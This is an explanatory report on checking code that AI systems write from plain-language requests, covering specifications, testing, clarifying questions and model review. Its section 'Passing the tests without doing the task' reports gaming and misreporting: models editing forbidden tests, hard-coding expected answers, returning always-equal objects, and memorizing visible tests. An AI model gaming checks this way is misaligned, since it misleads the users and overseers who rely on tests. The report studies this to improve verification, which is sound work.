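# Verifying and understanding code that AI systems write from natural-language specifications

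## Code written from plain-language requests, and what it means to check it

Much new software now starts with a person describing in ordinary language what a program should do. A language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) then writes the program. When the model works as a coding agent, it plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little supervision, and it may return thousands of lines. Checking the code means finding out whether it does what the person wanted. People do this by running the program on examples, proving theorems about it, having another model review it, or reading it, and these methods establish different things.

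Some programmers still read every line of AI-written code. Others practise what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named vibe coding, in which the developer describes the program, accepts the result with little or no review, and can "forget that the code even exists". Some projects have a rule that no human reads the code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats vibe coding as the purest case of the intent gap, the difference between what a user meant and what the program does. This gap has always existed in programming, but Lahiri argues that models widen it because they produce code faster than people can review it and because their code looks right even when it is wrong.

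### From request to running system

One of Lahiri's examples is a request to take a list of integers and remove duplicates. Given the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader will expect [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, and another will expect [1, 3, 4], with the 2 gone because it appeared twice. Someone cleaning up a mailing list wants the first result, and someone looking for customers who bought exactly once wants the second. A human programmer would know from the job which one applies, or would ask. A typical model writes `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number, without warning a user who wanted [1, 3, 4].

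A specification, which states what a program should do rather than how it does it, should have come between the request and the code. It can be informal, written in ordinary language, or formal, written so that a machine can check it. Very often nobody writes either kind, and the model goes straight from request to code. The choice between the two readings then becomes an easily missed detail in one line.

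Suppose the user clarifies that every copy of a repeated number should be removed. The source code, the text that programmers read and edit, can still be wrong. A program that compares each number only with its neighbours correctly turns [1, 2, 2, 3] into [1, 3], but it leaves [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] unchanged. Testing it only on sorted lists would not reveal the error, because equal numbers are always next to each other in a sorted list.

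For languages such as C, a compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and a faulty compiler can change the meaning of a correct program. Programmers rarely worry about this because the common compilers have had decades of heavy use, but a new compiler lacks that record. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile real databases and a working Linux. By de Moura's account, it also contains fixed values whose only purpose is to satisfy its test suite, and nobody was formally verifying it.

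The program also has to run on real data and hardware. The obvious way to drop repeated numbers is to count how often each entry occurs in the whole list. That takes 25 comparisons for a list of five and a trillion for a list of a million, so getting the correct answer takes hours. Nothing in the request specified a running time. De Moura gives a more serious example of the same problem. A model rewrites a library that encrypts web traffic, and the new version passes every test, but one branch depends on bits of the secret key. The outputs are all correct, but the running time now varies with the key, and an attacker who can measure it precisely can learn something about the key. A proof that the running time does not depend on the key would have caught the flaw, if somebody had thought to include that requirement in the specification.

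### Correct relative to what?

The basic vocabulary of checking fits on a very small function. This one drops every value that appears more than once:

```python
def drop_repeated(values):
    return [v for v in values if values.count(v) == 1]
```

It goes through the list and keeps each value whose count in the list is exactly one.

A precondition is what must hold before a piece of code runs. Here, the precondition is that `values` is a finite list of integers. This matters because Python treats the truth value `True` as equal to the number 1, so the code returns an empty list when given `[1, True]`. Under this precondition, that result is not a bug, because the caller should not have passed in such a list.

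A postcondition is what must hold when the code finishes. Adapting Lahiri's version, every value in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every value that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. In symbols, for every v:

v ∈ result ⇔ count(v, values) = 1

A test runs the code on one input and checks whether the output is right. For example, a test could run `drop_repeated` on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and check that it returns [1, 3, 4]. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right. Here it is the expected list, but it could also be the postcondition, evaluated by machine on the output, or a person reading the output. Lahiri points out that even a single expected output is a small piece of formal specification.

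A proof is an argument that covers every input the precondition allows. The proof for this function is short. The code keeps a value exactly when its count is one, so the result includes every value with a count of one and no others, as the postcondition requires. This reasoning doesn't depend on which list is given. Tests cannot cover every list, because there are about 10⁴⁸ lists of just five 32-bit integers. In formal verification, a person or a model writes the proof in machine-checkable logic, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows.

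A middle course is to leave the postcondition in the finished program and evaluate it every time the function runs. These runtime checks cover every input the function actually receives, but they slow the program and reveal a fault only after it has happened.

The standard notation for all this goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who set out the logic behind it in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

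{P} C {Q}

and means: if P holds before code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For the example, P is "`values` is a finite list of integers", C is the call `result = drop_repeated(values)`, and Q is the formula above.

A Hoare triple requires Q to hold only if C finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. Computer scientists call this weaker guarantee partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program stops.

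A triple can only show that code is correct relative to a specification. If C is the model's one-liner from earlier, the triple is false, because the result contains a 2. If Q is changed to "the result contains each distinct input value once", the same one-liner satisfies it. Specifications are also easy to get slightly wrong, as the postcondition above shows. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the list [4, 3, 1, 1] satisfies it, because every value in that list occurs once in the input and no such value is missing. The postcondition doesn't rule out scrambling the order or repeating the 1, so a program that returned this list would be provably correct, though few users would want that result.

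### Three questions that come apart

So "has anyone checked this code?" is really several questions, and it helps to keep them separate:

- Does the code meet the specification?
- Does the specification match the intent?
- Does any person understand the code?

Machines can do most of the work of checking whether code meets a specification. Test runners, runtime checks and proof checkers all do this, but they provide evidence of different strength. De Moura describes the difference as one between confidence and a guarantee, and adds that it is hard to say how much confidence a given set of tests deserves. A system that optimizes hard enough against a fixed set of tests can learn to pass those tests and little else, as apparently happened with the C compiler.

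Matching the user's intent is a separate problem, because the intent is in the user's head, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can serve as the oracle for a specification. De Moura is more hopeful about what proof contributes here, because attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions that the tests and code share and that testing would therefore miss. This works for assumptions that contradict the specification, but not for a misreading in the specification itself. If a model misreads "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy", writes the postcondition accordingly and proves its one-liner correct, the proof succeeds and the user still has the wrong list. The user does gain a short, explicit statement to disagree with, which is useful, but somebody has to read it. De Moura also observes that for a voting system or a medical device, it is difficult to settle who gets to decide what "correct"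 means.

Understanding a program is also separate from knowing that it is correct. A person can understand a program thoroughly and see that it is wrong, and a program can meet a specification that captures exactly what the user wanted even though nobody can explain how it works. That may be fine for a sorting routine, but it is more of a problem when the requirements change, or when the system fails in a way the specification didn't cover and someone has to work out why. Researchers call this missing understanding cognitive debt.

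All three questions are at least tractable for code, because each statement in a programming language has a defined effect that a person can read and a machine can analyze. The network that wrote the code, by contrast, consists of billions of numerical weights that nobody assigned a meaning to.

### How much code models write, and how much of it people check

Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock-market listing. A Chinese financial news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports from the same filing that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The speed at which engineers read code has probably not increased by nearly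 as much.

Anthropic builds with its own product and is surely an extreme case. Among developers at large, the AI-generated share of new code was 47% in a 2026 survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (LeadDev, 2026) reported in March that a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a code verification firm, put the share at 42% of committed code. De Moura's February essay gives 25–30% for Google and Microsoft. These surveys and companies count different things in different populations, so the numbers do not form a trend.

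Estimates of how many organizations run such code vary even more. In July 2026, Sauce Labs' *The enterprise AI code verification crisis* (2026) reported that 83% of organizations had production code that was more than 10% AI-generated. The same month, *AI-generated code is in production at 44.7% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) described a survey for Flux in which fewer than half of organizations ran any AI-generated code in production. Another 35% generated code with models but kept it out of production because they could not see well enough what it changed. Sauce Labs surveyed 400 American executives and engineering leaders, while the Flux survey covered 309 engineering leaders and practitioners on five continents, which may account for some of the difference.

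The most quoted late-2026 figure on checking AI-written code comes from a November survey by TestMu AI (formerly LambdaTest), which sells a platform for testing software with AI agents. TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) reports the survey; merging code means accepting it into the shared codebase. The Chinese edition of TestMu AI's announcement (2026) adds that only 41% of teams run automated checks on AI-written code before merging it, and that 44% see more defects reach production.

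*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a second November survey, in which the publication LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The two surveys are therefore compatible, because people look at the code but merge a good deal of it without fully understanding it. In the second survey, 47% also said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

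The companies that ran these surveys sell code checking themselves, and their numbers come from people describing their own teams, not from measurements of code. Shipping unchecked code is also not new. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI generated code* reports that Tricentis, another testing company, found that 60% of organizations ship untested code in 2026, compared with 63% the year before. The explanations have changed, however. In 2025, 40% blamed accidental lapses. Now 32% admit to doing it knowingly, mostly under pressure from management to move fast, and three in ten blame the volume of AI-generated code.

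Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the code that developers produced but not the software that companies shipped. A backlog in code review would explain this, and 45% of the respondents in Kerner's report named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. CodeRabbit's own engineers manage their backlog by sorting changes by risk. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of their low-risk changes ship without human review, while changes to payment logic or access permissions should go to an engineer who owns that part of the system.

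## Turning a plain-language request into a specification

"Remove duplicates" could mean turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. A one-line postcondition is enough to specify which, but the user has to notice the ambiguity first, and nothing in the wording shows it.

### Why a model guesses

A language model writes a program token by token (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word) and must produce one particular program, even when the request left a question open. According to *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a request with several plausible readings doesn't fully determine the code, so the model resolves the ambiguity implicitly. The reading it chooses depends largely on the code that accompanied similar words in its training data. Most people who ask to remove duplicates probably want to keep one copy, so that guess is sensible on average. Lahiri objects that nothing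 connects the guess to this particular user.

The model could also stop and ask for clarification, but the usual coding tests give developers little reason to train models to do this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that these tests supply complete requirements and score only the final code. An agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that would have asked.

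The gaps in a request can be very small. One task in *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Other tasks don't specify whether a range includes its endpoints, how to break ties, or what to return when no solution exists.

### Is a model just a higher-level compiler?

People who expect programmers to stop reading code often compare models to compilers. When C became popular, some programmers resisted it because it gave them less control than assembly, the readable form of a processor's instructions. Today few C programmers look at the assembly their compiler produces. On this view, people will program in English, and few will look at the C or Python that a model produces.

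*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, rejects the comparison, noting that the same prompt can produce different code on different runs. A request to "add error handling" might lead to exceptions, input checks, error codes or logging. Outputs do vary, but this is a weaker objection than the ambiguity of the request. A team can save the generated code and never regenerate it. Repeatability alone also wouldn't help much, because a model that always answered "remove duplicates" with the same line would still give the wrong list to anyone who intended the other meaning.

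The stronger objection is that a compiler preserves meaning. The C language standard defines what a C program means, so a programmer can show that a compiler is wrong by comparing its output with the standard. Plain-language requests have no such standard, so nobody can show that [1, 2, 3, 4] is a mistranslation of "remove duplicates", only that this user wanted something else.

Even code can leave meaning open, as Trail of Bits found when it asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a small C function into Python. The function returns n + 1, and so did all three translations. But C integers have a maximum, typically 2,147,483,647, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when a program adds one to it. Python returns 2,147,483,648. Whether the difference matters depends on what the original programmer expected at that limit, which isn't recorded in the code. A careful translator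 can at least find this gap and ask about it, because the C standard lists the behaviour as undefined, but English has no equivalent list.

Trail of Bits also describes a failed repair to Vendetect, its tool for detecting copied source code. Vendetect crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, rewrote the function, and submitted the new code with a detailed explanation. The crash stopped, but Vendetect then produced no results. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the Mac's file system doesn't distinguish by default. The repair succeeded if "fixed" means only that the crash is gone, but the developer obviously also wanted the tool to keep working. The new code failed the tool's tests, which specified part of that requirement.

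### Dijkstra's objection, and a reply

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that people should not want to instruct machines in their native languages. He was responding to supporters of the idea, who saw formal notation as a burden that a cleverer machine could take over from people. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, so the choice of interface also affects the total amount of work, and a bad one can create more for both sides.

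Formal notation keeps communication manageable because a few simple rules determine which steps are legitimate, and these rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary language. Dijkstra argued that mathematics got stuck in Greece because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole gave it symbols. He wrote that what we call the naturalness of our own language comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". A request like "remove duplicates" makes sense but is incomplete, and the incompleteness is also easy to miss.

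He also suspected that machines programmed in English would be as difficult to build as to use. People have now built them, so his argument now applies only to their use.

When people make requests of each other, much imprecision does no harm, provided the listener can tell which gaps matter and will ask about those. Someone who asks a colleague to clean up a mailing list doesn't say what should happen if the list is empty, and doesn't care. Formal notation would make them decide anyway.

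A better reply is that formal notation is valuable, as Dijkstra argued, but the user doesn't have to start with it. The user begins in English, the model proposes a formal specification, the user corrects it, and a machine checks the code against the corrected specification. Dijkstra came close to imagining this when he considered what would have happened if natural language had been the only way to use computers. He guessed that computer science would consist mainly of the "black art" of getting from natural language to a well-defined formal system, and that doing it well might take a few thousand years. Models now produce a first attempt in seconds. The formal text can then exclude nonsense, as he wanted, provided the user can tell whether it matches what they meant.

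### Four kinds of formal specification

Lahiri arranges formal specifications on a spectrum from partial to complete. The stronger guarantees cost more.

| Kind | For "remove duplicates" | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Low; works in any programming language | The code is right on the listed inputs |
| Code contracts | The postcondition as a line of Python, evaluated on every run | Someone must state a general rule, and the program runs slower | The program detects any violation when it happens |
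| Logical contracts | The same rule in a language with a built-in verifier, such as Dafny | A specialized language, and a proof | The rule holds for every input the precondition allows |
| Domain-specific languages | A notation in which the specification is detailed enough to generate the code | Designing the notation and a verified compiler for one kind of task | The generated code meets the specification by construction |

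A single test is enough to distinguish the two readings of "remove duplicates", so tests are an efficient way to catch misunderstandings. They are much less effective at catching ordinary bugs on inputs that no test covers.

Code contracts cover more inputs, but checking them can be slow. The postcondition, if written with Python's `count`, would take hours to check on a list of a million different numbers, so a team might leave it on during testing and turn it off afterwards. Models can write useful contracts. In work that Lahiri describes, postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's runs, had missed some of these bugs.

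A logical contract covers all lists, so someone has to prove that the program satisfies it. The contract also has to be complete to be very useful. The postcondition for `drop_repeated` still allows a scrambled order and repeated entries. To rule those out, it must also require the result to list each value once, in the input's order, which makes the specification about as long as the one-line program. The specification becomes more useful when somebody rewrites the program to handle a million numbers quickly, because the same specification applies to the longer code.

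The compiler analogy does hold for domain-specific languages. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system in which AI agents read the English documents that define network data formats and translate them into a small formal language called 3D. A verified compiler then turns the 3D text into a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data, in C or Rust. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. The compiler preserves the defined meaning of the 3D text, but the step from English to 3D is still an interpretation, which the system tests and refines. The approach also depends on the task being narrow, because a domain-specific language that covered all software would just be another programming language.

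### Specifications that stay in prose

Many developers now write informal specifications for their coding agents. In vibe coding, the user's intent exists only in a chat session, where colleagues can't review it and later agents can't read it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers or agents write the intended behaviour in a file, typically in Markdown, and agents write the code from that file. The study found such files in over 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all first added in 2025 or later.

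*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) compares the main tools. GitHub's Spec Kit turns a prompt into a detailed specification, then a technical plan, a list of tasks and finally code, with a person reviewing each stage. Amazon's Kiro also takes the user through requirements and design before it generates code. Tessl goes furthest, because people maintain the specification and the tool regenerates the code from it.

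A written specification lasts longer than a chat and gives reviewers something to object to, but as Lahiri points out, a machine still can't check code against it. The sentence "the system removes duplicates from the customer list" could pass through all of Spec Kit's stages without anybody noticing that it has two readings. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six such frameworks, identifies Spec Kit's dependence on the agent's interpretation of the documents as its greatest weakness. Tessl's approach increases the risk, because each regeneration of the code could follow the other reading. Teams can reduce the risk with little effort by putting examples in the file, such as "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]", which are easy to read and also serve as tests.

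### TiCoder: finding the example that matters

Users often can't think of an example that would expose a misreading of their request, because they don't know which misreading to guard against. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a Microsoft Research system that finds such an example by comparing programs.

The user describes a function in ordinary language, and a model generates many candidate programs and many candidate tests. Suppose it writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number and four drop every repeated number, but one of those four also sorts its output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

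score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

A test with input [1, 2, 3] and expected output [1, 2, 3] scores 0 because all ten programs pass it, so the user's answer would not distinguish between them. A test with input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and expected output [1, 2, 3, 4] passes on six programs and fails on four, so it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. TiCoder prompts the user to confirm or reject the highest-scoring test.

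If the user says no, TiCoder discards the six programs that pass. It can then ask whether [3, 1, 2, 1] should give [3, 2]. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the program that sorts, leaving three. The user ends up with a shorter list of programs and a set of approved tests, which can catch later changes that break the function.

The user can also answer "undefined", meaning that the input violates the precondition, but then the question is wasted because TiCoder can't discard any programs. For one function, the top-ranked test used an empty list, on which 8 programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined".

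Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 people. Each participant did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to identify the one correct program out of five. Participants got 40% of the tasks right with an assistant that only showed them the five programs. Another assistant first asked them to accept or reject two tests, then removed the programs that contradicted their answers. With it, they got 84% right, reported less mental effort and took no longer.

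Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia. The experimenters also chose tests that each ruled out one or two of the five programs, so the study measured how well people use good questions, not whether TiCoder can find them. Fakhoury and colleagues tested that separately on two standard sets of Python problems, using the reference solution in place of a user. On one set, a single answer raised a GPT-4 model's accuracy from 67% to 82%. This is an upper bound because the reference solution never makes a mistake.

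People make mistakes, particularly when they have to work out the answer themselves. When a third assistant asked participants to supply the expected output, they got 64% of the tasks right, not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

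TiCoder also can't detect a misreading that all its candidates share. If every candidate keeps one copy of the repeated 2, every test of that case scores 0, so the user never sees the question. Generating more varied candidates would help, but Lahiri notes that this becomes expensive for large programs.

### How often coding agents notice and ask

An agent can ask directly, without first generating dozens of programs, but only if it notices that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software problems from GitHub, each in its original form and in a shortened version with details removed. The models almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned them. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked nothing on 44% of the shortened problems. Telling it that questions were critical to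 success cut this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good as Claude at solving the original problems, never asked under any of these instructions.

When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it achieved with full descriptions. It asked roughly four questions per problem, fewer than Qwen's roughly six, because it looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

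Many gaps in a request become visible only once work has begun. Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks around such gaps, with three to five in each, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated human. On the software tasks, four leading models of early 2026 succeeded 67–85% of the time with full information and 1–9% when they had to decide what to ask. The drop looks so extreme partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The models found 24–36% of the gaps, and an agent with a one-in-three chance of finding each of four independent gaps would find them all about 1% of the time. The skill seems to be trainable, since a smaller model that was rewarded for asking relevant questions asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on.

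In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang and colleagues deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and found that better reasoning did not lead models to ask better questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, and 0.24 with extended reasoning switched on. Models sometimes found one missing detail but rarely found two in the same problem. They did best on details about units and numerical precision, and worst on details such as how to break ties or whether updates happen one at a time.

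*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group, borrows TiCoder's use of disagreement between programs. A model lists possible questions, with two plausible answers to each, and writes three programs for each answer. The method keeps a question only if the two sets of programs behave differently on some input. With GPT-5.5, the agent asked 37% of the necessary questions, up from 15%. About half of the questions it asked were necessary, compared with 59% when the model decided for itself. For an older method that compares programs written from the original request, the figure was 20%. Programs can disagree because one has a bug, even when the request is clear.

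Data from actual use are somewhat more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. But people rarely interrupt it, and the comparison doesn't measure how many necessary questions it failed to ask.

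The newest models do well when they are told to ask clarifying questions before they write code. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6% without questions, 49% with them, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed more than half of the gap between incomplete and complete requirements, though Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements.

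Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, separately from the coding. For 6–8% of the requirements, depending on the model, the agent correctly explained what the software should do and then wrote code that failed that requirement's tests.

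## Checking code with tests and with other models

An agent can understand a request and still write code that doesn't carry it out, so somebody has to check the code itself. Most teams do this by running it. Every test needs an input and a way to judge the output, called an oracle, and testing methods differ mainly in where these two come from.

### Four ways to test a program

For an example test, a person or a model writes down an input and the expected output. For instance, given [1, 2, 2, 3], `drop_repeated` must return [1, 3]. The program passes or fails on that one list. The test misses any case its writer didn't think of, so the faulty program that compares each number only with its neighbours passes.

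A property-based test replaces the expected output with a general rule. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) gives the example that adding any two numbers should produce the same sum in either order. For `drop_repeated`, the rule could be the postcondition. The testing tool generates hundreds of lists, checks the rule on each, and reports any list that breaks it, usually after shrinking it to a short one such as [0, 1, 0].

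Tests can miss bugs because a rule is too weak, such as a postcondition that permits a scrambled order, or because the inputs are poorly chosen. If the tool picks ten numbers at random from all 32-bit integers, the chance that any two are equal is about 1 in 95 million, so the program that compares only neighbours would pass almost indefinitely. Picking numbers from 0 to 9 would expose its bug almost immediately.

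A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs, often made by altering earlier inputs that reached new parts of the code. It usually checks only for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Fuzzing is therefore easy to set up, because it needs no rules specific to the program. But most bugs in most programs don't show up as crashes, according to lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. With only these general checks, a fuzzer would miss a bug that makes a program return the wrong list without crashing.

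Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference. The second program is the oracle, which might be a trusted older version or a slow but obviously correct one. Testers don't have to work out the correct answers in advance, but the method misses errors that both programs share. It also raises false alarms wherever the correct answer is undefined. Regehr and Livinskii note in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* that compilers exploit C's undefined behaviour in different ways. To compare compilers, they need a generator that produces only programs free of undefined behaviour.

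### A bug that needs a rare input

Regular expressions are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else a single b". In the text "zabb", the first match starts at the z and covers the whole text, but an older version of a widely used Rust library returned just "b". A programmer cited this bug as a case against random testing because his generic fuzzer never found it. The library didn't crash, and he had no oracle to tell him the result was wrong. The input is also very specific, one of about 735 billion six-character patterns made of printable characters, though only 4,096 of those use just the four characters in this one.

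In reply, *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a purpose-built fuzzer with an oracle. The fuzzer first found a different bug in the same version of the library, then found the original one. matklad concedes that this is weak evidence for fuzzing in general, since whoever wrote the fuzzer knew what to look for.

A long run of passed tests says little about bugs this rare. If a fraction p of inputs triggers a bug, then N random tests all miss it with probability

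(1 − p)ᴺ

If a bug affects one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will all pass 99% of the time. A service that handles a billion requests a day would hit that bug about a thousand times daily, and an attacker would look for it. Testers can choose their inputs more cleverly, or they can turn a fuzz test into a theorem about every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the second approach.

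### Tests that share the code's mistakes

The model that writes the code often writes the tests too. If it misreads "remove duplicates", its tests will contain the same misreading, and passing them shows only that the code matches the model's interpretation. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that human testers are useful because their assumptions differ from the programmer's, and that this difference shrinks when one model does both jobs. The essay offers no measurements, but there is older evidence that even separate authors make some of the same mistakes.

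Having several teams write the same program and taking the majority result improves reliability less than engineers of safety-critical systems once hoped, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as expected if failures were independent, because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

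Language models have even more in common than those students did, because they learn from much the same text. Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than if they had guessed at random. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure may not hold for code, but tests written by another company's model are probably less independent of the code than they appear.

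Models also write weak tests when they understand the task. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd, a compression format, under 26 instructions, such as to use fuzzing, property-based testing or the proof system Lean. Luu then scored the programs on hidden tests. No instruction helped dramatically, and programs written without extra instructions scored well above average. The agents used the named techniques superficially. When told to use property-based testing, they often generated random data that the program rejected, and when told to use formal methods, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. To test a feature that reads four streams of data, an agent might supply four identical streams, which would hide any bug that swapped them.

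Tests can be partly independent of the code if they are derived from something else. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python packages from their documentation and code, then tests them on generated inputs. A property taken from the documentation can contradict the code, while one taken from the code may repeat its bug. This approach works best on established packages, where people wrote the documentation. If a model wrote both the documentation and the code, both may contain the same misreading of the specification.

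### Passing the tests without doing the task

Developers train coding models partly by rewarding them when their code passes tests. Earning such a reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it by altering tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while an altered test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions tell models to stop and point out any faulty test, so a model that follows them should pass 0% of these tasks.

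GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when a single expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained puzzles with a single wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the required answer, or that counted its calls so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

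On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. On the software projects, where the prompt was already strict, letting the model flag a task for human attention cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also worsened performance on the ordinary, solvable tasks. These rates describe 2025 models on tasks they could pass only by cheating, so they don't show how often models cheat on everyday tasks.

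Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used 30 solvable tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see tests of individual features, such as selecting, joining and grouping records in a database. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real queries do. The measure was

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

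Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on almost every task. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was at most 21 percentage points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points in the worst case, meaning that the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorized answers to the visible tests. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues also count the whole gap as reward hacking, so an agent that honestly builds features that don't work together gets the same score as one that memorizes answers, though both results are equally misleading to someone relying on the visible tests.

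Other measurements from 2026 are lower. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models took shortcuts at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero), and simple changes to the environment removed most of the shortcuts. But models with rates near zero took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks. Gui (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in November. In *Coding or Cheating?*, nearly every model tested on hard problems looked for the official fix in places such as the project's history.

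Code can also pass tests without solving the underlying problem, even when the model isn't trying to cheat. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security flaws. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place.

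### Finding logic bugs

Models can also look for bugs directly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) compares four ways of using models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. These rules, or invariants, are often unwritten, so breaking one may not cause a crash that a fuzzer could detect.

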